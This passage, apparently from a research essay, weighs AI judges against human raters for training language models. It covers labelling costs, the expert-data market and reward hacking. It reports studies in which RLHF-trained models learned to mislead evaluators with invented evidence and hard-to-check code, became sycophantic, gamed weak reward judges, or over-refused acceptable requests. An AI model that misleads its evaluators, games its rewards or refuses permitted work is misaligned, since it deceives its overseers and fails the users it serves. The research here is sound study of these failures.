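Even where AI feedback matches human feedback, a simpler method might work better than either. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, using a common recipe for open models. The model first imitates answers written by GPT-3.5, then learns by DPO from GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers. The second stage raised some models' scores by more than 10 percentage points.

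When GPT-4 wrote the answers for the first stage, models that only imitated these answers did as well as or better than models that went through both stages of the original recipe. Adding GPT-4's feedback brought little or no further gain. Results were similar when Anthropic's Claude was both author and judge. The test should have favoured feedback, because the model that scored the final answers had also supplied the training labels, using the same prompt. So most of the benefit in the usual recipe came from bringing in a stronger model, which a developer could also do by training on its answers.

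To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a task with 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile for quality and a weak student's on the 40th. The student improved after training on 500,000 correctly labelled comparisons of its own answers, but it stayed well below a student that imitated the teacher, because its own answers included almost none of the best ones for the feedback to reinforce.

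AI comparisons may not even be cheaper than AI-written answers, because a model that compares has to read two whole answers, while a model that writes reads only the question. With people, comparisons are usually cheaper. Many people who would struggle to write an excellent answer can recognise one, so the paper warns against applying its conclusion to human feedback. The conclusion also depends on having a stronger model to copy, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

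This casts doubt on the size of the gains in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but not on the comparison between AI and human labels, because the policies trained with each started from the same weak baseline. For summaries, that baseline had learned from human-written examples that weren't very good, and people preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to these 79% of the time. Training the baseline on summaries by the largest PaLM 2 instead might have achieved much of that improvement.

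### Can the judge be very small?

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) trained a judge with only 125 million parameters on half of a set of 100,000 crowd-labelled pairs and had it label the rest. They then trained some policies on the judge's labels and others on the human labels for the same pairs, and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model.

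| Labels | Policy with 1.3 billion parameters | Policy with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 4.84 | 6.91 |
| People | 4.63 | 6.69 |
| GPT-4, with instructions only | 4.52 | – |

GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts and rated policies trained on the two kinds of label about equally good. Yet the small judge agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

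Tao and Li conclude that the human labels were unreliable too. When the small judge disagreed with the human label, the reward model used to score the policies gave the judge's choice the higher score 44% of the time. In one case, a crowd worker had chosen a question about what "health benefits" meant over an answer that recommended kale and broccoli. Most disagreements were between answers of similar quality, where a mistake does little harm.

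Another of their experiments suggests that the test also wasn't very sensitive to the labels. They trained a policy only on the pairs where the small judge had contradicted the human choice, and it scored 4.01, compared with about 2.2 before any training. Each policy had first learned to imitate the answers its judge chose, and almost any answers from a working assistant would teach a raw language model to behave like one. That imitation probably produced most of the rise from 2.2 to 4.84, leaving only the remainder to depend on whether the labels came from humans or AI.

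No people judged Tao and Li's policies, but human raters did compare models in a later study on the same crowd-labelled dataset, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). In that study, a small classifier supplied the labels based on a model's internal activations, and four people made 250 comparisons for each pair of models. With DPO, the classifier's labels did worse than 50,000 original human labels, though clearly better than random ones. With IPO, a related training method, they did better than the human labels.

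In both studies, the cheap judge had learned from human labels, so the results show how much a judge can do with existing human labels. Tao and Li's judge came close to human labels after training on one-sixteenth of the dataset, or about 6,000 pairs. The comparison with GPT-4 also suggests that a weaker judge trained on a few thousand labels for the task can do better than a far more capable judge given only a general instruction, at least when those labels define the task.

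### Safety training from written rules

Constitutional AI left its judge to decide what "harmful" meant. OpenAI wanted more control over which requests a model refuses and how. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke its rules into yes/no statements, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. For each answer, a grading model estimated the probability φᵢ that statement *i* was true. The total reward was

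*R* = *R*(helpfulness) + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ,

where the first term comes from a reward model trained on human labels. The researchers set the weights *w* so that a perfect refusal scored above a rude one, and a rude one above an answer with forbidden content. They labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

For comparison, annotators who had been applying similar safety rules for months rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. Their experience made them a stronger human baseline than the crowd workers in the other studies. Researchers who knew the rules well then judged the trained models without knowing which was which.

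| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Acceptable requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| AI grader with rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combined the two measures into one score, which was 97.1 for the AI-graded model and 91.7 for the model trained with human labels. But that score counts an unnecessary refusal as heavily as an unsafe answer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, two automatic detectors flagged 4.1% and 4.8% of the AI-graded model's answers as unsafe, about four times the rates for the model with human labels (1.0% and 1.2%). A developer who looked only at the combined score would miss this difference, which for some kinds of request could matter far more than the refusals.

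This doesn't prove that the AI grader was worse at recognising unsafe content, because the two models may only differ in how they balance caution against usefulness. The researchers could shift that balance by changing the mix of training prompts. The human-labelled data had also needed fixing. At first it contained too few examples of refusals that raters had marked down, so the first model trained on it refused every acceptable request in the test.

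The grader had to be large. One comparable in size to GPT-4 judged 94% of the statements correctly, while three smaller ones got 75%, 68% and 44% right. With smaller graders, the policy stayed about as safe but refused more acceptable requests. A developer who measured only safety would not notice that the grader was too weak.

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI later taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about the relevant parts before answering. A judge model scores the answers against the specification where RLHF would use human labellers, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) builds on this method by penalising unsafe answers according to their severity and rewarding helpfulness in the rest, instead of rewarding correct refusals. OpenAI's use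 of specifications in its products shows that it considered them good enough, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison with human labels like the one by Mu and colleagues.

Rules are harder to write for privacy, where the right answer depends on who is asking and why. In *PrivacyAlign*, people compare two answers to each training prompt, mark what each leaks or leaves out, and explain their choice. One version of the AI judge reads these notes when it scores new answers to that prompt. Another learns from the notes on all the prompts, then scores answers without them.

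### Where parity holds

AI judges agree with people more often on narrow questions than on overall quality.

| Question for the judge | Agreement with people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Are these statements about the answer true? | 94% | Mu and colleagues |
| Which summary is better? | 78% | Lee and colleagues |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 72% | Lee and colleagues |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 69% | Lee and colleagues |
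| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (small judge) | 61% | Tao and Li |

The judges and tasks differ, so the table is only a rough guide. But *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hate speech on TikTok, found the same pattern with newer models. When the question was split into parts, AI labels trained better classifiers than human labels did on three of the four models tried, at a tenth of the total cost. AI labels didn't have this advantage when the labellers were asked a single overall question. Having more labels probably helped too, since a tenth of the money still bought more AI labels than human ones. Most of the AI labellers leaned towards false alarms, and people still provided the correct answers for testing.

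On open-ended writing, recent AI judges and people can agree on which of two models is better but disagree on how often its writing is better. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four AI judges and a group of non-experts compare a trained model with the model it was trained from.

| | Trained model better | Tie | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
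| Majority of people | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

With ties excluded, the AI judges and the human raters both favoured the trained model about 85% of the time. But the AI judges picked a winner in many cases where people called a tie. They may have picked up real improvements that non-experts missed, or they may have favoured features that people don't care about. The test was too small to show which, and it included no experts.

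There is therefore good evidence that AI judges match human raters on short summaries, ordinary chat and narrow questions with clear rules. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical review, reports that they do as well as humans on summaries and dialogue, but warns that an overconfident or biased judge can distort what the policy learns. In a November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that nobody has fully established where AI feedback beats human data, and that no study has examined the balance between them across a broad range of tasks. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback but expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

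AI judges remain largely untested on work that takes an expert hours to judge. Current judges are far stronger than PaLM 2, but developers also ask them to judge much harder work. *JudgmentBench* found only a weak correlation between GPT-5.4's and people's rankings of professional work. That is a reason to doubt current judges, although Lee and colleagues' results show that low agreement doesn't always lead to a worse policy. To test whether these judges can replace experts, someone would have to train one policy on a current judge's labels and another on experts' labels, then have different experts compare the two policies' outputs.

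## Was human feedback the stronger method to begin with?

Testing whether AI judges can replace people makes sense only if people are the better judges. One reason to doubt that they are is that, in Lee and colleagues' harmlessness experiment, AI labels produced a less harmful policy than human labels did. People also often disagree about which of two answers is better, and sometimes they share a preference for the wrong one.

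### How often do raters agree?

The public dataset MultiPref includes every rater's choice, so agreement between raters can be measured. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two crowd workers judged each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268.

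*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that even the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other, the two groups still gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Using crowd labels instead of expert ones didn't change the ranking of the six models in the dataset, so most of the differences cancelled out. But Jha estimates that with ten models there would be an 86% chance that at least one would change rank.

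People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 68% of the time, and 59% of the time when their first preference had been slight. Suppose a rater has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with probability *q* each time. Two reports then match with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

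which is 0.68 when *q* is 0.8. On that assumption, a judge that knew the rater's true preference would still match a single label only 80% of the time. An AI judge that agrees with people on 78% of pairs may therefore be closer to the ceiling than it looks. The sample is small, though, and people's tastes probably vary more on how an assistant should use its memory of them than on most questions.

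Whether human feedback was stronger depends heavily on the task. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), human experts' marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.949, where 1 means identical marks, and every AI grader fell short of that. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three people with a background in tax law marked 20 statements from exam answers. Their marks had a correlation of 0.367, and all three agreed on only three statements. The AI grader's marks followed their average closely. Both groups knew their subject, so the difference in human agreement probably has more to do with how clearly each task defines a right answer.

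Agreement may also fall as models improve. The experts in *GDPval* agreed most often about the output of weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from human work. The benchmark's AI grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another.

It also matters which people an AI judge agrees with. All three AI judges that Jha tested on MultiPref agreed with crowd workers more than with experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) found the opposite on 85 pairs, chosen mainly because two groups of human raters disagreed about them. GPT-4 matched the highly trained in-house raters 64% of the time and the outside raters 44%.

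### Agreeing with the user

Biases that raters share matter more than random disagreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for one such bias, a preference for sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowd-worker comparisons, on 23 features, such as truthfulness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the worker had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Workers also favoured truthful answers.

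In a second test, crowd workers compared two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The test was deliberately hard, since the workers had no internet access and the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

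Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates claims that deserve agreement from claims that don't. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Raters | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
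|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall bias toward agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement on some claims that called for correction, which fits with GPT-4o becoming sycophantic when OpenAI trained it on clicks from ChatGPT's users. Annotators in Community Alignment leaned slightly against agreement, so the level of sycophancy in human feedback varies between datasets.

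Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Among randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it.

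### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run tests on it.

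For the reading task, the researchers trained models against two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
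|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The reading models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

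The evaluators were weak judges from the start. On the reading task, they were wrong more than 40% of the time before any RLHF, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. By the value formula, a label that is 57% accurate is worth about 2% as much as a perfect one. In the task-specific case, their judgements became worse than guessing.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the reading experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that the policy couldn't have worked out the answers to 86–88% of the questions, and the reward models were never given the passages. With the full text and a newer model, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retest the task-specific reward.

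Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that truncation is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check it. This defence narrows the result to models whose training gave them little chance of being right and no reward for it. Those models did mislead the evaluators. The programming result is less affected, because truncation shortened only about a third of the problems and the reward came from running real tests.

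*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other experiments. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluators' top rating, but four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims, became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks.

### Does every rating record a preference?

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. RLHF assumes that a rater has a preference and that the question captures it. Survey researchers have found for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot that depends on the wording.

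Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of both in existing datasets. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to the same request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

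This makes agreement with people a weaker test of an AI judge. If a rater would have answered differently with different wording, a judge that matches the answer may only have learned to react to the wording in the same way, and a judge that disagrees isn't necessarily wrong.

Raters' explanations may be unreliable too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. The swap came after the choice, so this doesn't show the original choices were wrong. But the finding is a problem for methods that give raters' explanations to an AI judge, as *PrivacyAlign* does.

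One reply is that better statistical models can handle unstable ratings, since someone who prefers answer A in three-quarters of contexts has a weak preference that is still worth learning from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for genuine but weak preferences, and they think raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their objection is stronger when wording pushes many raters the same way, because that error is systematic. They also say it is unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

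AI judges can be just as unstable. When Jha changed only the required format of one judge's verdicts, the judge repeated its earlier verdict on 47.2% of 500 pairs. Swapping the order of the two answers being compared reversed the three judges' choices on 24% to 45% of pairs. By contrast, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no sign that people favoured the first or second answer.

### What time and tools change

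Many of these results come from people who were in a hurry or couldn't look things up, so the results don't show that a well-equipped expert would do badly. Liu and colleagues got much more useful labels from people who had search engines and AI assistants. Even with extra time, though, people don't always judge well.

OpenAI's CriticGPT is a language model trained with RLHF to point out faults in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training labels. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent around 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the bugs that contractors had planted. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors wrote shorter reviews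 and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. When contractors edited its reviews, the results were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on these reviews produces a better policy, and they warn that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases.

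CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down as heavily only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

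In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly measured how accurately people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual errors. The AI system searched the web and reported its confidence in each verdict.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
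| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain cases, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, a single unaided person reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set. At that point, search evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

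Price is therefore a poor measure of a judge's strength. In this study, people were the weaker judges on most sentences but the stronger ones on about 15%, and their accuracy changed with practice and with what they could see. Replacing a hurried rater with an AI judge may leave the labels just as good or even improve them, but it could make them much worse where raters have good tools or where the AI makes errors that people would catch. To find out which is the case, a developer needs answers more reliable than either judge's. Jain and colleagues got theirs from human raters whose work they considered high quality.

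## Have developers stopped paying for human judgement?

Even where experts are clearly the better judges, a developer has good reasons not to use them on every output. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 judgements and each takes an expert half an hour. At an assumed $50 an hour, the experts would work 50,000 hours and cost $2.5 million. An AI judge at one cent per judgement would cost $1,000. Because each expert judgement costs 2,500 times as much, the value formula implies that the AI judge would need to be right only 51% of the time to provide the same value per dollar as a perfect expert, provided its errors were random.

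A modern run would also use up 100,000 judgements in about four steps, at the batch size of about 25,000 outputs in *MiMo-V2.6*. Each AI judgement would cost more than one cent, because reading 110,000 tokens at an assumed $1 per million would cost 11 cents, bringing the AI judge's bill to $11,000. The human bill would rise too, since an expert would need more than half an hour to read an output the length of a novel.

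### Delay, and what developers see first

Each training step has to wait until its outputs have been judged. Suppose the 100,000 outputs come in 100 steps of 1,000, and the developer has 100 experts on call. Each expert judges ten outputs per step, which takes five hours, so the whole run needs 500 hours of judging, or about three months of eight-hour working days. Hiring 1,000 experts would cut that to 50 hours, but hiring more wouldn't help because each judgement still takes half an hour. Raising the per-action oversight budget therefore shortens the delay only up to a point, and labels added after training has moved on would be out of date.

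The benefits of switching are also easier to see than the losses. Someone comparing a run that used experts with one that used an AI judge can look up the cost, the finishing date and the benchmark scores. But if the cheaper run produced a model that hides its mistakes slightly more often, nobody will notice unless someone tests for it.

### What the laboratories disclose

Developers say little about who judges their models' outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that workers hired through data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour), and that the training data included synthetic data from other models. The passages on training data and crowd workers give no quantities for the crowd work or the synthetic data.

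AI models also supply some of Anthropic's preference labels. According to Toloka, a data vendor, Anthropic says it uses the principles in Claude's constitution to help generate conversations, responses and preference rankings. Anthropic therefore uses both human and AI labels, in unknown proportions.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but does not specify whether the preferences came from people or models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists three earlier GPT models as sources of synthetic data and mentions experienced professionals who created examples of real knowledge work. The official form may explain some of the omissions, since it covers where the training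 content came from but has no field for who judged the model's outputs.

OpenAI's system cards don't make clear whether the company still pays for human judgement. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI mentions information provided or generated by users, "human trainers and researchers". In the GPT-6 Astra card, it attributes better alignment partly to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by humans, AI or both.

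Leaked documents obtained by the technology site 404 Media are more specific. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes Project Lily, a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers. Among other things, they check that ChatGPT isn't too sycophantic, the fault that forced OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. So OpenAI still pays people to judge outputs for at least one property that its automatic tests had missed.

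An outsider trying to measure directly how far models have replaced people would need to know how many labels came from each and how much each kind of label counted towards the reward. Without those figures, the best available evidence is how much developers spend on human work.

### The market for expert data

Mercor hires professionals to produce training data and evaluations for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. In November 2025 it was paying them over $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day.

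Mercor's accounts fit those payments. The Information obtained a financial document in July 2026 (summarised in Chinese by 茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models. Contractors receive about two-thirds of revenue, which at June's rate of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

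The largest developers could afford the $2.5 million in the example, which is less than the $4 million Mercor pays out in a day. But people still couldn't judge everything. If all of Mercor's contractors did nothing but rate outputs for one developer, at $25 per judgement, they would make 160,000 judgements a day, enough for about six training steps on the scale of *MiMo-V2.6*.

Scale AI, an older competitor, has had a more difficult year. Its latest confirmed valuation is $29 billion, set when Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion (新浪财经, *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官*, 2026). In July 2026 it appointed a new chief executive, which Dina interpreted as a turn towards business customers (*Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, 2026). In December it cut dozens of jobs from the team that helps AI laboratories refine their models, but said it was still investing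 in that business (Faisal, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, 2026). The cuts could reflect falling demand for human data, but Mercor's growth suggests otherwise, and Meta's competitors have an obvious reason not to buy from a company that Meta half owns.

Vendors' revenue also leaves out work that developers do themselves. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted some of its own engineers into labelling data, and describes open revolt in their 6,500-person unit. Meta had stopped using Mercor after a security breach in March and hadn't resumed by July. That may or may not be why it turned to its engineers, but their time presumably costs Meta far more than $50 an hour.

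Developers can spend more in total without getting more careful work for each task. The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Nearly all of those who had worked for Mercor said that a project's demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. One worker, called Katya in the article, earned $8 an hour less on a later project than on her first and was expected to do harder work in the same time. Another worker's time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. In an essay for Longreads (2026), a contractor describes being hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

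### From rating answers to writing the test

The work people are paid to do has also changed. Outlier, a platform that Scale AI launched in 2023, paid people by the hour to label data, write test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of a model's outputs, according to Nieman Lab. Ratings like these produced chatbots that sounded intelligent but were often too unreliable to be useful. Models had improved faster at programming, where a computer can test whether the code works. AI companies wanted a similar way to check work that has no automatic test, such as financial analysis or advertising copy, so they began paying professionals to write down what good work must contain.

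On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. The table lists the main kinds of work described in the feature that 凤凰网 translated.

| Product | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| Rating | Judges a chatbot's answer, with or without a rubric |
| Rubric | Lists what a good answer must contain |
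| Golden output | Writes an ideal answer |
| Reasoning trace | Explains the steps to that answer, in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud |
| Stumper | Finds a request that the model can't yet handle |
| World-building | Creates the emails, calendars and documents of an imaginary company, for AI agents to work in |

Only the first of these consists mainly of judging outputs, although a worker writing a stumper also has to recognise that the model has failed. Building a world can be a large job. One team had to produce at least a hundred files about an imaginary mining company considering investing in data centres. A second team then used such files to set tasks the model would fail, and wrote rubrics for them.

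In October 2026, Surge AI, another large vendor, published *DAYJOB*, a test of this kind that puts AI agents in 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files. In one, a client asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent worked out correctly that she could get a tax break on either date, but didn't warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. An answer key with only the right dates would have passed that answer. A tax professional who knows that sales get delayed can add the warning as a criterion, and an AI judge can then check every later answer for it.

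Rubrics reduce both the cost and the delay. *MiMo-V2.6* uses 1,568 prompts in a training step, with 16 answers to each. If an expert took four hours to write each prompt's rubric, at $50 an hour, the rubrics would cost about $314,000, compared with $627,000 for having experts judge all the answers at $25 each. If the developer used each prompt ten times, during one run or across several models, the expert's work would cost $1.25 per answer. Experts can also finish the rubrics before training starts, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

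### When the human label comes from a chatbot

Developers may also be getting less human judgement than they pay for. Cox reported in September 2026 that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

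Mercor told 404 Media that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. But catching them isn't easy. An internal document tells those reviewing contractors' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished suspiciously fast. The document also warns reviewers not to tell contractors what gave them away.

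Shorter deadlines make cheating more tempting. The worker whose time limit fell to three and a half hours turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer. Then she asked a different chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

It isn't clear how many of today's expert contractors use language models to do their work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowd workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. The estimate covers one writing task, so it may not apply to ratings or to specialists. Ratings would be harder to check because a click on answer A looks the same whether a person or a chatbot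 chose it.

If raters copy their answers from a chatbot, cheap labels can replace expensive ones without the developer deciding to switch, or even knowing. The developer still pays $25 for each label, but some are worth no more than the one-cent kind. Checking whether raters agree may not expose the problem, because honest raters often disagree, while two raters who copy the same chatbot will agree almost every time, even when it is wrong. A vendor that treats agreement as a sign of quality could therefore keep the cheats and dismiss the honest workers. AI judges would also seem to match human judgement better than they do, because some of the "human" labels would come from another model.

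Liu and colleagues found that AI help doesn't always make labels worse, but they had planned for that help and measured its effect. A developer who doesn't know that a label came from a chatbot can't correct for the chatbot's biases.

Some human labels are worthless for other reasons. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If one rater in ten always chose the worse answer and the rest were always right, the labels would lose more than a third of their value under the value formula.

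### Has human work been displaced or moved?

The largest training runs produce too many outputs for people to score more than a small share of them. In that sense, automated scoring has already replaced human scoring, starting with the reward models of RLHF. But developers haven't stopped paying for human judgement. Mercor's payments to contractors more than doubled in nine months, and a growing part of the work seems to be deciding what an AI judge should look for.

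This gives AI judges the narrow questions that they answer best, and it lets one hour of an expert's time influence many more outputs.

Mistakes spread the same way. A tired rater who misjudges one answer spoils one label, but an expert who writes a bad criterion affects all 16 answers each time the prompt comes up, or 160 labels after ten uses. Zhu and Kang found this kind of permanent error very damaging.

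The expert also stops seeing what the policy does. Whoever writes a rubric has to predict the policy's faults, and a policy trained hard against the rubric may develop ones that nobody predicted. People who read the answers can object to faults they had never thought of, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. Stumpers help a little, because they start from a failure that a person has seen. But they direct attention to tasks the model can't do, so people may never look closely at a model that does a task well but misleads the user about how it did it.

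Whether this spending contradicts the premise that developers choose between methods by measured results also depends on what they buy. Foody writes that laboratories want models that do "economically valuable work", and an expert's rubric for a tax return or a legal brief helps with that in a way that benchmarks can show. Most of the spending on experts may therefore fit the premise. Project Lily is better evidence against it, because OpenAI is paying people to look for sycophancy, which users tend to like. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of work, so total spending on human work could keep growing even if developers paid for less human judgement about safety.

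## What happens when a model is trained hard against a weak judge?

Suppose an AI judge is right about 92% of ordinary answers but always overrates one kind of bad answer, which makes up 2% of a developer's test set. The judge is right about 90% of the test set, and the developer may reasonably accept that accuracy. If training then teaches the policy to write that kind of bad answer 80% of the time, the same judge will be right about only 18% of the answers it scores. Raising the measured reward in this way, without doing the task better, is called reward hacking.

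### Why training favours the judge's mistakes

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

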